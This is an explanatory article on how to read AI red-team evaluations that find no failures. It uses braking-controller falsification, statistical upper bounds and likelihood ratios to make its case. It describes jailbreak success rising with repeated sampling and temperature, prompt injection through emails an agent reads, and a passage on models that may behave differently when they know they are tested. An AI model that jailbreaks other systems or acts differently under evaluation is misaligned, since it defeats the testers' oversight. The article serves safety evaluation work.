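# Interpreting red-team tests of AI models that find no failure

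## Falsification, red teaming and the meaning of a clean result

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in an unwanted way, either by hand or with a program that searches for attacks. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that the results go into safety reports, press releases and system cards (the technical documents that accompany a release). When testers record no failure, the outcome is called a clean result. It is harder to interpret than a failure, which shows at least that the system can fail. A clean result might mean that the system is safe, but it might also mean that the testers looked in the wrong places, stopped too early, or didn't notice a failure when it occurred.

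Engineers who test cars, aircraft and industrial controllers have long had the same difficulty. They search a simulation of the system for an input that makes it violate a stated requirement, a process they call falsification. Their case is easier to understand than the AI one because the requirement is a formula and the failure is something like a crash.

### One crash and a thousand safe runs

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind another car going at the same speed. One second after the car ahead starts to slow down, a controller brakes the following car at 6 m/s² until it stops. The tester chooses the input, which is the speed of the car ahead over time. The requirement is that the gap between the cars stays above zero. A counterexample is an input that makes the system violate this requirement.

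A bare pass or fail gives the tester no hint about what to try next, so the tester also records the smallest gap in each run. A large gap means a comfortable pass, a small one a near miss, and a negative one a crash. A number that a search tries to push towards failure in this way is a search score. Control engineers often call it robustness, the margin by which the requirement holds. If the car ahead brakes to a standstill at a steady rate of $a$ m/s², and $a$ is 5 or more, the smallest gap in metres is

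$$30 + \frac{20^2}{2a} - \left(20 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6}\right).$$

The score is the starting gap, plus the distance the car ahead needs to stop, minus the distance the car behind needs to stop (including the 20 metres it covers before its brakes come on). At $a = 5$ the score is 16.7. At $a = 8$ it falls to 1.7, so the tester has reason to keep increasing $a$. At $a = 9$ it is −1.1, which means the cars collide.

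That one run shows that the requirement is false, because the requirement covered every input, and further safe runs can't change this. The tester still has to check that the crash is real and not an artefact of the simulation. For this reason, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, only begin by searching a learned approximation of the system, which takes less computation to run. They then run each candidate on the system itself to remove the spurious ones.

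Now suppose the tester had never made the car ahead brake harder than 5 m/s². A thousand runs would all be safe, with no gap under 16.7 metres, even though the controller has the same fault. They would show that those thousand inputs are safe, but a million more like them would still miss the fault. In this toy case, we can solve the formula and find that the controller becomes unsafe when the car ahead brakes at about 8.6 m/s². We can't do the same for real systems. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) points out that whether a system of this kind meets its specification is in general undecidable, which means that no algorithm always stops with the right answer.

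*Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, by Koschi, Pek and colleagues, provides a real counterpart to the braking example. It tested controllers that keep a car at a distance from the one in front. The researchers treated each controller as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs, and used the leading car's motion as the input. They found collisions in state-of-the-art systems even when they assumed no reaction delay, the assumption most favourable to the controllers. According to Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, the leading car's motion in these failures was complex enough that traditional sampling would rarely have found it. A tester who simulated random traffic would therefore probably have got a clean result for a controller that crashes.

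The word "falsification" recalls Karl Popper's point that one contrary observation refutes a universal theory, while no number of favourable ones proves it. Here a counterexample refutes a much narrower claim, which *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes as the claim that one system meets one requirement.

### Three tasks, and what "nothing found" means for each

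"We tested it and found nothing" can describe quite different kinds of test. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) consider a system operating in a simulated environment. An adversary perturbs the environment through a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$, such as the movements of other cars or noise in a sensor. The simulation $f$ turns the disturbances into a history of what happened, $f(\mathbf{x})$, and a safety property $\psi$ sorts histories into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The property must have the form "this bad thing never happens", so that a single run can refute it. "The car eventually arrives" doesn't qualify, because the car might still arrive after the run ends. They distinguish three tasks within this set-up.

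Falsification looks for any disturbance $\mathbf{x}$ such that $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$, however far-fetched. If it finds none, we know only that the search has used up its budget. The software that Kundu and colleagues built ends such a run by declaring failure, meaning that the search failed to find a counterexample. Whether this outcome is reassuring depends on how likely the search was to find a counterexample if one existed, which the result alone doesn't show.

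Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the counterexample with the highest probability $p(\mathbf{x})$. In the braking example, this would be the most ordinary behaviour of the car ahead that still ends in a crash. The analysis needs a model of how probable different disturbances are, which can come from expert knowledge or from data. Adaptive stress testing, usually a form of reinforcement learning, is one method for this task. If the search finds no failure, it follows that any remaining failures are improbable only if the search would have found the probable ones.

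Failure probability estimation asks how often the system fails when disturbances arise as the model $p$ describes:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right].$$

The simplest method draws disturbances at random from $p$ and counts the failures. If there are none, the estimate is zero, but the true probability may well be higher. For example, if one trip in a thousand contains a fatal braking pattern, a thousand independent trips will pass without a crash about 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). The count does support an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the result at a stated confidence, here 95%.

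Only the last of the three tasks turns a clean result into a statement about frequency, and it requires runs drawn from $p$. A falsifier picks inputs because they look dangerous, so its safe runs don't belong in the count unless the tester corrects for how the search picked them. People still conflate the tasks. Even Corso and colleagues write that if no failures appear, confidence in the system's safety will increase with additional sampling. That is plausible as a general remark, but it doesn't specify how much confidence should increase, and Stanford AI Lab lists that question among the problems that still need research.

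A proof of safety would make this testing unnecessary, and such proofs exist for small neural networks. Language models have millions or billions of parameters, and Corso and colleagues judge networks of that size generally too large for the proof techniques, which leaves black-box testing.

### From controllers to language models

Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace red teaming to United States military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended. The practice later spread to computer security, airport security and eventually AI. They contrast it with benchmark evaluation, which scores a model's answers to a prepared set of questions. They compare benchmarks to the routine tests that programmers rerun after every change, and red teaming to looking for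 new bugs and writing the tests that would catch them. Red teaming in this sense is very close to what a falsifier does.

| Part | Braking controller | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers test | The controller in a simulated car | The target: the exact model version, instructions, filters, tools and settings |
| What the testers vary | A disturbance: the speed of the car ahead | A prompt, or the output of a tool, such as an email that the agent reads |
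| What must hold | A formal requirement: gap above zero | A failure criterion: the written rule for which behaviour counts as a failure |
| What checks it | A formula applied to the simulated run | A judge: the person or program that decides whether a response or action meets the criterion |
| What guides the search | Robustness: the smallest gap | A judge's score for how close the response came to failure |
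| What settles the matter | A run that ends in a crash | A transcript that meets the failure criterion |
| What describes realistic inputs | A probability model of traffic | Records of real use and real attacks, where they exist |

Two more terms have no exact equivalent in engineering. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is and what aims, access, skill and effort they have. An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met, under a stated rule for counting repeated tries.

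The correspondence is loosest at the judge. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle early on and none afterwards gives a peak of 119.6 and a robustness of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and −0.21, a counterexample. The formula separates the two runs without any exercise of judgement. (The first car does exceed 120, shortly after the 20 seconds are up. By the rule as written this doesn't count, and a reader who cares about speeding in general should want to know that.)

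To test whether a model "sends private data to an unauthorised person", someone has to decide which data are private, who is authorised, and whether a vague hint counts as disclosure. Nobody can write this failure as a formula over speeds and times. A program that makes such decisions, called a judge, goes wrong in ways that a distance measurement does not. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team program that reported many successful attacks, but most were refusals that the judge flagged because they quoted the harmful phrase. Describing a judge takes two numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity.

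Another difference is that the braking controller always responds the same way to the same input, while a language model usually picks its words partly at random. A prompt that fails on one try may therefore succeed on the next. Kaur cites a case from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 in which one prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. A tester who tried that prompt only once would have had about an even chance of seeing no disruption.

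### An invented report

In a hypothetical but typical case, a company has built an office assistant on a language model and given it access to email. The assistant must not send private data to unauthorised people. Testers wrote 60 prompt templates and made 10 variants of each, giving 600 single-turn prompts (with no conversation before or after). They collected one response to each prompt, and an automated judge flagged none of the responses. Three experts each ran a campaign from scratch and also found no failures.

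Here an attempt is one input, conversation or task that the testers give to the target and score. A campaign is one complete adaptive search, started from scratch, in which each attempt may depend on earlier ones. The report thus has 600 scored attempts with an attack success rate of zero, and three campaigns without a counterexample. Even if the report is entirely accurate, a reader can still draw false conclusions from it in several ways.

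It is easy to read too broad a claim into a clean result. "The assistant does not leak private data" is a claim about every input and every setting, like the claim that the braking controller never crashes. The testers observed only that one judge flagged none of 600 responses. Kaur insists that a measured harm rate is a property of the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method together, and that changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

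There may also be too few attempts. The 600 prompts come from 60 templates, and if the assistant handles one variant of a template well, it is likely to handle the others well too. Ten variants therefore provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. Kaur counts an expert's hundred messages as one trial if each is written in light of the last reply, so the three campaigns amount to three trials.

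Alternatively, the judge may have missed something. According to *Agentic Security*, the simple pattern-matching judges that come with most red-team programs flag about 90% of successful attacks and about 30% of harmless replies. Such a judge would have raised about 180 false alarms over 600 harmless responses. The judge in the invented report raised none, so it must be far more reluctant to flag responses. That could mean it is a good judge, but it could equally mean that it misses real leaks, and we can't tell which from the report.

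A test may also miss a failure because nobody tried the inputs that trigger it. Coverage measures how much of the possible input space a test has sampled, and the tester who stopped at 5 m/s² had poor coverage in the one direction that mattered. If all 600 prompts are things a user might type, they leave out instructions that an outsider hides in an email the assistant reads.

The deployed assistant may differ from the one tested. Its users will hold long conversations, and the company may change its instructions or connect it to a calendar. Verma and colleagues therefore argue that red teaming has to cover the entire application, including its filters, search functions and tools, and not just the model. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking test inputs to deployment inputs, zero failures in the test put no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

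A weak search can find no faults in a system that has many, so the choice of search method matters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) ran two search methods on simulated cars with adaptive cruise control, using 1,000 samples per run. With the cars in a single-lane platoon, a sampling method found 528 counterexamples on average and a reinforcement-learning agent found 104. On a multi-lane road, the sampling method found 118 and the agent found 155. A tester who ran only one method could not have known how many counterexamples the other would find. One remedy is a planted-flaw control, in which testers run the same search on a model known to have the flaw and measure how often the search finds it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the detection rate.

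Finally, the model may be able to produce the behaviour and yet not have shown it. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do but doesn't do by default, and it takes effort, skill and sometimes access that an ordinary user lacks. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates elicitation because it may change how the model behaves. It can also make the planted-flaw control misleading, since a search that reliably exposes the flaw in the reference model may do worse against a target that behaves differently under test. Kaur observes that the clean result is then weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

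## Stating what the clean result is meant to show

A company can cite the same clean result for several different claims, and evidence that is adequate for one may be worthless for another. A reader needs to know which claim the company is making before judging whether 600 prompts and three campaigns are enough to support it. Five claims are common.

| Claim | Applied to the office assistant | What it would need |
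|---|---|---|
| No failure exists | It never sends private data to an unauthorised person | A proof that covers every input |
| Failures are rarer than a stated rate in ordinary use | Fewer than one request in 10,000 leads to a leak | Enough requests that represent real use, and a judge known to catch leaks |
| An attacker with a stated budget will not succeed | An outsider with a week to spend can't extract data | Several independent campaigns by people with that skill, access and time |
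| This version is safer than the last | It leaks less often than the version it replaces | The same test on both versions, large enough to reveal the difference |
| The model lacks a capability | It couldn't leak data even if someone tried hard to make it | Determined elicitation, by a method that works on models known to have the capability |

### What the invented report could support

The invented report can't support the first claim, for the same reason that a thousand safe runs couldn't show that the braking controller was safe. Even a weaker reading needs care. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low, since red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources.

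The second claim is about ordinary use, which the testers didn't sample. They wrote 60 templates meant to provoke leaks. Concluding from these tests that the assistant is safe in ordinary use requires the extra assumption that attacks are harder to resist than everyday requests, which may be true. But a user might, without intending an attack, ask the assistant to forward a long email thread, forgetting that someone quoted a salary near the bottom. The templates may not include anything like that request. The report could support a narrower claim about how often the assistant fails on prompts like the ones the testers wrote, provided that the judge works.

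The three campaigns are relevant to the third claim. Strictly, "will not succeed" is another claim about every possible attack, so campaigns can show at most that such an attacker would probably fail. Even that weaker claim requires the company to state how long the experts worked, what they knew about the assistant, and whether they could send it emails as an outsider would. Without those facts, the budget is unstated and a reader can't tell which attackers the campaigns represent.

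The report doesn't support the fourth claim, because the testers examined only one version. If the previous version also produced no failures on the same prompts, the results would show no difference between the versions. Comparing versions takes many prompts when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, the chance is 22.6%.

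On the fifth claim, Kaur argues that a clean result carries almost no weight however many prompts the testers used. A model that can produce a behaviour but very rarely does will pass nearly as often as a model that can't produce it at all. A reproduced failure is much stronger evidence. If the procedure has a 1% chance of reporting the behaviour falsely, one such finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. This argument applies to tests that depend on a rare behaviour happening to turn up. A clean result would be informative if the search nearly always drew the behaviour out of capable models. For the office assistant, though, the fifth claim fails for a simpler reason. The assistant can read private mail and send mail, so it plainly can leak, and what the company hopes to show is that it won't.

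### The threat model and the quantity behind the number

Even the narrower claims remain vague until someone says what counts as a leak, which leaks matter, and what the attacker may do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out a threat model that fixes all three. They define it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request that it ought to refuse. It has three parts:

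$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}).$$

The success criterion $s$ takes a response and the request that produced it, and returns 1 if the response is a real failure and 0 if it isn't. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes what attackers want, such as getting the assistant to send the payroll file to an outside address, and how much weight each goal gets. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover everything else that governs the attack, including the attacker's resources, information and constraints. Together, these three elements cover more than a description of the attacker, because $s$ defines what counts as success.

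Testers use a judge in place of $s$ and a finite list of prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}$. From these they compute an attack success rate, which is an estimate of the probability of success under the threat model. Statisticians call that probability the estimand. In the invented report the estimate is zero, and nobody disputes it as a description of the 600 scored responses, but the estimand may not be low.

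Chouldechova and colleagues explain the distinction with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the people in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the treatment infers that it will help other patients too, and judges that three-year survival is the right thing to measure, even though it leaves out side effects, for instance. A larger sample can strengthen the inference but doesn't show whether survival is the right measure. Similarly, a red team could define failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure its frequency very precisely, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

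For the office assistant, the company has given a rough version of $s$, since it forbids sending private data to unauthorised people. It hasn't described $\mathcal{D}$ at all. The 60 templates are a sample, but we don't know what they were sampled from. They might mostly concern customer records and rarely mention salaries. Some of $\mathcal{C}$ is clear from the design, because each prompt stood alone and received one response.

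### One try or many

That last condition matters more than it seems to. Testers who report an attack success rate differ over how many tries they give each goal. Write $L(P)$ for the model's response to a request $P$, and $L(P)_k$ for its $k$-th response when someone sends the request repeatedly. Two quantities that both go by the name "attack success rate" are then

$$\alpha_1 = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(P);P) = 1\right], \qquad \alpha_K = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{k \le K} s(L(P)_k;P) = 1\right].$$

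The first is the chance that a single try succeeds, and the second is the chance that at least one of $K$ tries does. If a particular request succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, making 90 tries instead of one raises this chance from 1% to about 60%.

We can't work out $\alpha_K$ from $\alpha_1$ alone. If a model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 80, 20% of the requests succeed whether each is tried once or 49 times. If a second model has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each try, its one-try rate is also 20%, but over 49 tries almost every request succeeds at least once.

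In their experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues began with a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, in which one attack scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. The lower-scoring attack used 500 steps to refine a string of characters to add to each prompt, then collected one response. The other collected eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words. A scoring program chose the most promising of these 392 responses, and the judge assessed that one. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the two scores don't show which attack is better.

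To find out how much the settings themselves mattered, they collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, the one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is). The rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

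They also looked at a study that compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 tries per goal, with a baseline of plain prompts tried once each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the study reported a baseline success rate of 0.31. When they sent the same 160 plain prompts 50 times each at temperature 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. The study's best jailbreak had scored 0.88 on that model and most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6, but a different judge scored them, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The 160 prompts also included harmless ones, such as a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers, so 0.83 isn't the share of dangerous requests that the model helped with.

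A temperature of 2.0 is also higher than most people would use. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used 0.8, a common software default. When they sampled one response from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unmodified harmful requests, all three of their judges found a success rate of zero. With 100 responses per request, the rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review. They did not repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results vary. Still, a tester who had stopped after one response per request would have reported a clean result, even though, by the manual count, about two in five requests succeeded when repeated.

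Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates don't indicate what a current model would do. The experiments still show why definitions matter, because a rate of zero for single tries means something different from a rate of zero for a hundred tries, whichever model the testers use.

In the invented report, each prompt got one try. Suppose each of the 600 prompts had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a leak on each try. The test would find no leaks about 55% of the time ($0.999^{600} \approx 0.55$), but an attacker who sent one of those prompts 1,000 times would succeed about 63% of the time. The clean result may therefore be useful evidence about an employee who asks once, but it leaves open whether an outsider who automates the requests would succeed. The report also leaves unclear whether the ten variants of a template count as ten goals or one. With no successes, the rate is zero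 either way, so readers can't tell from it how the testers counted.

### What the words "red teaming" leave open

Companies often say only that they have red-teamed a system. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that the term covers too many activities to reassure anyone. They examined 104 research papers and six publicly reported exercises on systems including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it, what the attacker can do or what testers should disclose. In some exercises, crowdworkers or visitors to a public event had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Two others lasted six or seven months before the system's release. Testers with little time tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

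They conclude that offering red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", a display of security that gives little protection. Their evidence comes from what companies had published by early 2024, and they acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They still call the tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient".

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) supports this criticism with measurements. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed along 13 dimensions, such as length and whether they defined harm. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, varying the instructions but not the attacking model or its method. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harm and 14.4% when they didn't. All the instructions came from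 five templates, so other features of those templates may explain part of the gap. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, not far below the 1.31 for changing the target model. They infer that an exercise can't be used to certify the absence of harms its instructions didn't ask testers to look for. If the company told its three experts to go after customer records, their lack of success is little evidence that salary data is safe.

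Red teaming doesn't have to measure anything to be worth doing, which is a good reply to the general complaint. Chouldechova and colleagues note that many exercises serve as an "existence proof" by turning up examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. Their objections apply to comparisons of success rates, not to this use. The six exercises in the 2024 survey support this reply, since each exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

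But the reply only applies to tests that find something. If one of the three experts had got the assistant to email the payroll file to a stranger, the company would have had a fault to fix, even if nobody had recorded how long the expert worked or what the instructions were. None of them did, so a reader needs those records to judge whether the experts had a real chance of finding a leak.

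## Calculating what zero failures rules out

We lack the records needed to interpret the three campaigns, but we can use the 600 single prompts in the invented report to calculate which failure rates would make a clean result very unlikely. The calculation assumes, for now, that the judge catches every leak and that each prompt is an independent random draw from some population of requests.

### The exact bound

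If the assistant fails on a share $p$ of these requests, it gets through one of them safely with probability $1-p$ and through all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the failure rate, the smaller this probability becomes. The upper bound $U$ is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 600 attempts, $U$ is 0.50%, or about one in 200. When $U$ is small, it is roughly $3/n$, because $\ln(1-U)$ is close to $-U$ and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Doctors need it when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 paper by Eypasch and colleagues that urged doctors to report an upper bound for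 complications that have not yet occurred.

A rate of one in 200 would mean about 5,000 leaks in a million similar requests. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent requests would have a 39% chance of getting at least one leak ($1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$). The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 0.50%, fewer than 5% of tests like this one would find no failures. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.50%, because that chance also depends on what we believed before the test. Corso and colleagues describe a Bayesian alternative that starts from such a belief and updates it after each run. If we start by assuming that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, this test result does give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.50%. But few people would think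 a 90% leak rate is as likely as a 0.1% one, and a different starting belief would give a different answer.

The usual formula for the margin of error is unsuitable when a test finds no failures. The formula is $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed failure rate and $n$ is the number of prompts. When $\hat{p}$ is zero, the margin is also zero, which would wrongly imply that 600 prompts had proved the assistant never fails. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which requires a large number of independent samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that evaluations of language models rarely meet that condition.

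Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which errs in the other direction. After $N$ runs without a failure, they write

$$\Pr\left[P_{\text{fail}} \ge p_0\right] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2}.$$

For 600 attempts and a failure rate of 0.5%, the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality is 1.94. No probability exceeds 1, so the inequality rules nothing out. The exact calculation gives a 4.9% chance of seeing no failures at that rate ($0.995^{600}$). Hoeffding's inequality is much weaker because it holds for averages of any bounded quantity and doesn't account for how little counts of rare failures vary. Getting the right-hand side down to 5% would take about 73,800 attempts without a failure, compared with 598 for the exact formula.

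### Related prompts

The bound is valid only if the testers drew the prompts at random from a distribution they can name and the outcomes are independent of one another.

The 0.50% bound holds for the average failure rate over the 600 prompts themselves, even if some prompts are more dangerous than others, as long as each response comes from a fresh conversation. If prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the chance of seeing no failures is the product of the terms $(1-p_i)$, which is never larger than $(1-\bar{p})^{600}$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_i$.

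Companies usually want to draw conclusions about similar requests that the testers didn't write. For that purpose, the 60 templates are the sample. The standard correction for related variants divides the number of attempts by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same template, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so the 600 attempts count as about 316 independent attempts, and the bound rises to about 0.94%.

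This is only an approximation. The design effect describes how much more an average varies when prompts come in groups, whereas the exact bound uses the probability of a clean result in a whole number of independent attempts. Kaur advises against putting the reduced sample size into the exact formula and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The two methods give these bounds for the invented report.

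| Correlation $\rho$ | Bound from the reduced sample size | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 0.94% | 0.71% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The two methods agree at the extremes but differ in between, where the approximation is too pessimistic. The choice of correlation matters more than the choice of method, but the testers can't estimate the correlation from the invented report because all 600 outcomes are the same. They would have to estimate it from a run that did produce failures, perhaps on an earlier version of the assistant, and assume that it still applies. Otherwise, they can choose a high value to be cautious.

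No correction of this kind makes up for failing to specify the distribution of prompts. Failure rates may also differ widely between subjects, which the overall bound wouldn't show. If only 12 of the 600 prompts asked about salaries, the upper bound for salary requests alone would be 22%, even if those 12 prompts were unrelated to each other.

### The cost of ruling out rare failures

Turning the formula around gives the number of independent clean attempts that a tester needs to rule out a given rate.

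| Failure rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

To claim that fewer than one request in 10,000 leads to a leak, a company needs nearly 30,000 attempts, 50 times as many as in the invented report. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts, enough for a bound of 0.14%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also gives the figure of 2,995, for software that reads amounts and account numbers, but warns against treating it as a universal sample size.

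Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

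Even this assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the cars killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so Kalra and Paddock thought a few million failure-free miles could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates for those. For deaths, they concluded that developers would need other kinds of evidence as well as test-driving.

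Their calculation assumes we know nothing about the car except its mileage. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking abundant precautions, which give some confidence before the first drive, so we should ask how much the failure-free miles add to that confidence. The contributor still finds best-case calculations useful because people continue to claim great safety from far too little evidence.

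### How far a clean result should shift belief

The same objection applies to the office assistant, since the company presumably had reasons to think it safe before the test. Kaur measures what the clean result adds by comparing two possible failure rates, a worrying rate $p_u$ and an acceptable rate $p_s$. The ratio of their probabilities of producing a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

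This is a likelihood ratio. We multiply it by our odds before the test, for the worrying rate against the acceptable one, to get our odds after a clean result. If $\Lambda_0$ is 0.1, the clean result cuts those odds to a tenth. If $\Lambda_0$ is close to 1, the odds barely change.

Kaur defines an evidential ceiling as the most that a single result can shift the odds, given how many attempts the testers can make. For a fixed set of prompts, a result with zero failures favours the acceptable rate at least as strongly as any other result, so $\Lambda_0$ is the ceiling on evidence of safety. Relabelling or combining the outcomes afterwards can't raise it.

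Kaur's examples set the acceptable rate at half the worrying one. The values below come from applying the formula to the 600 prompts in the invented report, assuming the prompts are independent. The last column shows how one failure in the 600 would have changed the odds.

| Rates compared | Effect of a clean result | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favours the lower rate by 20 to 1 | Favours the lower rate by 10 to 1 |
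| 0.2% and 0.1% | Favours the lower rate by 1.8 to 1 | Favours the higher rate by 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favours the lower rate by 1.35 to 1 | Favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Favours the lower rate by 1.03 to 1 | Favours the higher rate by 1.9 to 1 |

Finding no failures is therefore substantial evidence against a 1% failure rate, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. The evidence is weaker still when the prompts are related. With a correlation of 0.1 between variants, the beta-binomial model reduces the 20 to 1 ratio in the top row to about 8 to 1.

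If the worrying failure rate is 1%, Kaur calculates that 138 attempts without a failure are enough to halve the odds and 458 are enough to cut them to a tenth. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 attempts. The first version of Kaur's paper gave 298 instead of 299 and 457 instead of 458. Both earlier figures are slightly too low, since a model with a 1% failure rate passes 298 attempts 5.004% of the time, but the difference has no practical importance.

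There is also a rate below which testing more prompts stops being practical. If testers can afford at most $N_{\max}$ attempts and want to reduce the odds to a fraction $\tau$ of what they were, the worrying rate must be at least about

$$p_{\min} = \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)},$$

where $r$ is the acceptable rate divided by the worrying one. With 100,000 attempts, $r = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the minimum is about one in 72,000. For rarer failures, even 100,000 clean attempts can't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that companies should then rely on other evidence and not ask for larger test sets. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about cost, though. A laboratory that could afford a million independent attempts, with a judge to match, would have a minimum ten times lower. How small $\tau$ should be depends on the harm a mistake would do.

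Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. One failure in $n$ attempts has the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The factor $1/r$ favors the worrying rate, because a failure is more likely at that rate. The other factor counts against it, because the remaining attempts were clean. A clean result and a single failure shift the odds by the same amount when the worrying rate is about $\ln(1/r)/(2n(1-r))$, which is about 0.12% for 600 attempts and $r = 0.5$. The clean result shifts the odds more than the single failure when the worrying rate is above this value, and less when it is below.

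The algebra is correct, but "outweighs" can mislead. When the worrying rate is above 0.23%, twice the crossing point, a single failure also favours the lower rate, because a model with the worrying rate would probably have failed more often. In the top row of the table, both results support the lower rate, and the clean result supports it more strongly. A clean result is stronger evidence for safety than a failure is against it only when the worrying rate is between 0.12% and 0.23%.

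The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and anyone can check the formulas. The failure rates are less certain, because few companies publish estimates for current models, and Kaur calls her own choices "defensible rather than authoritative".

### Several categories and early stopping

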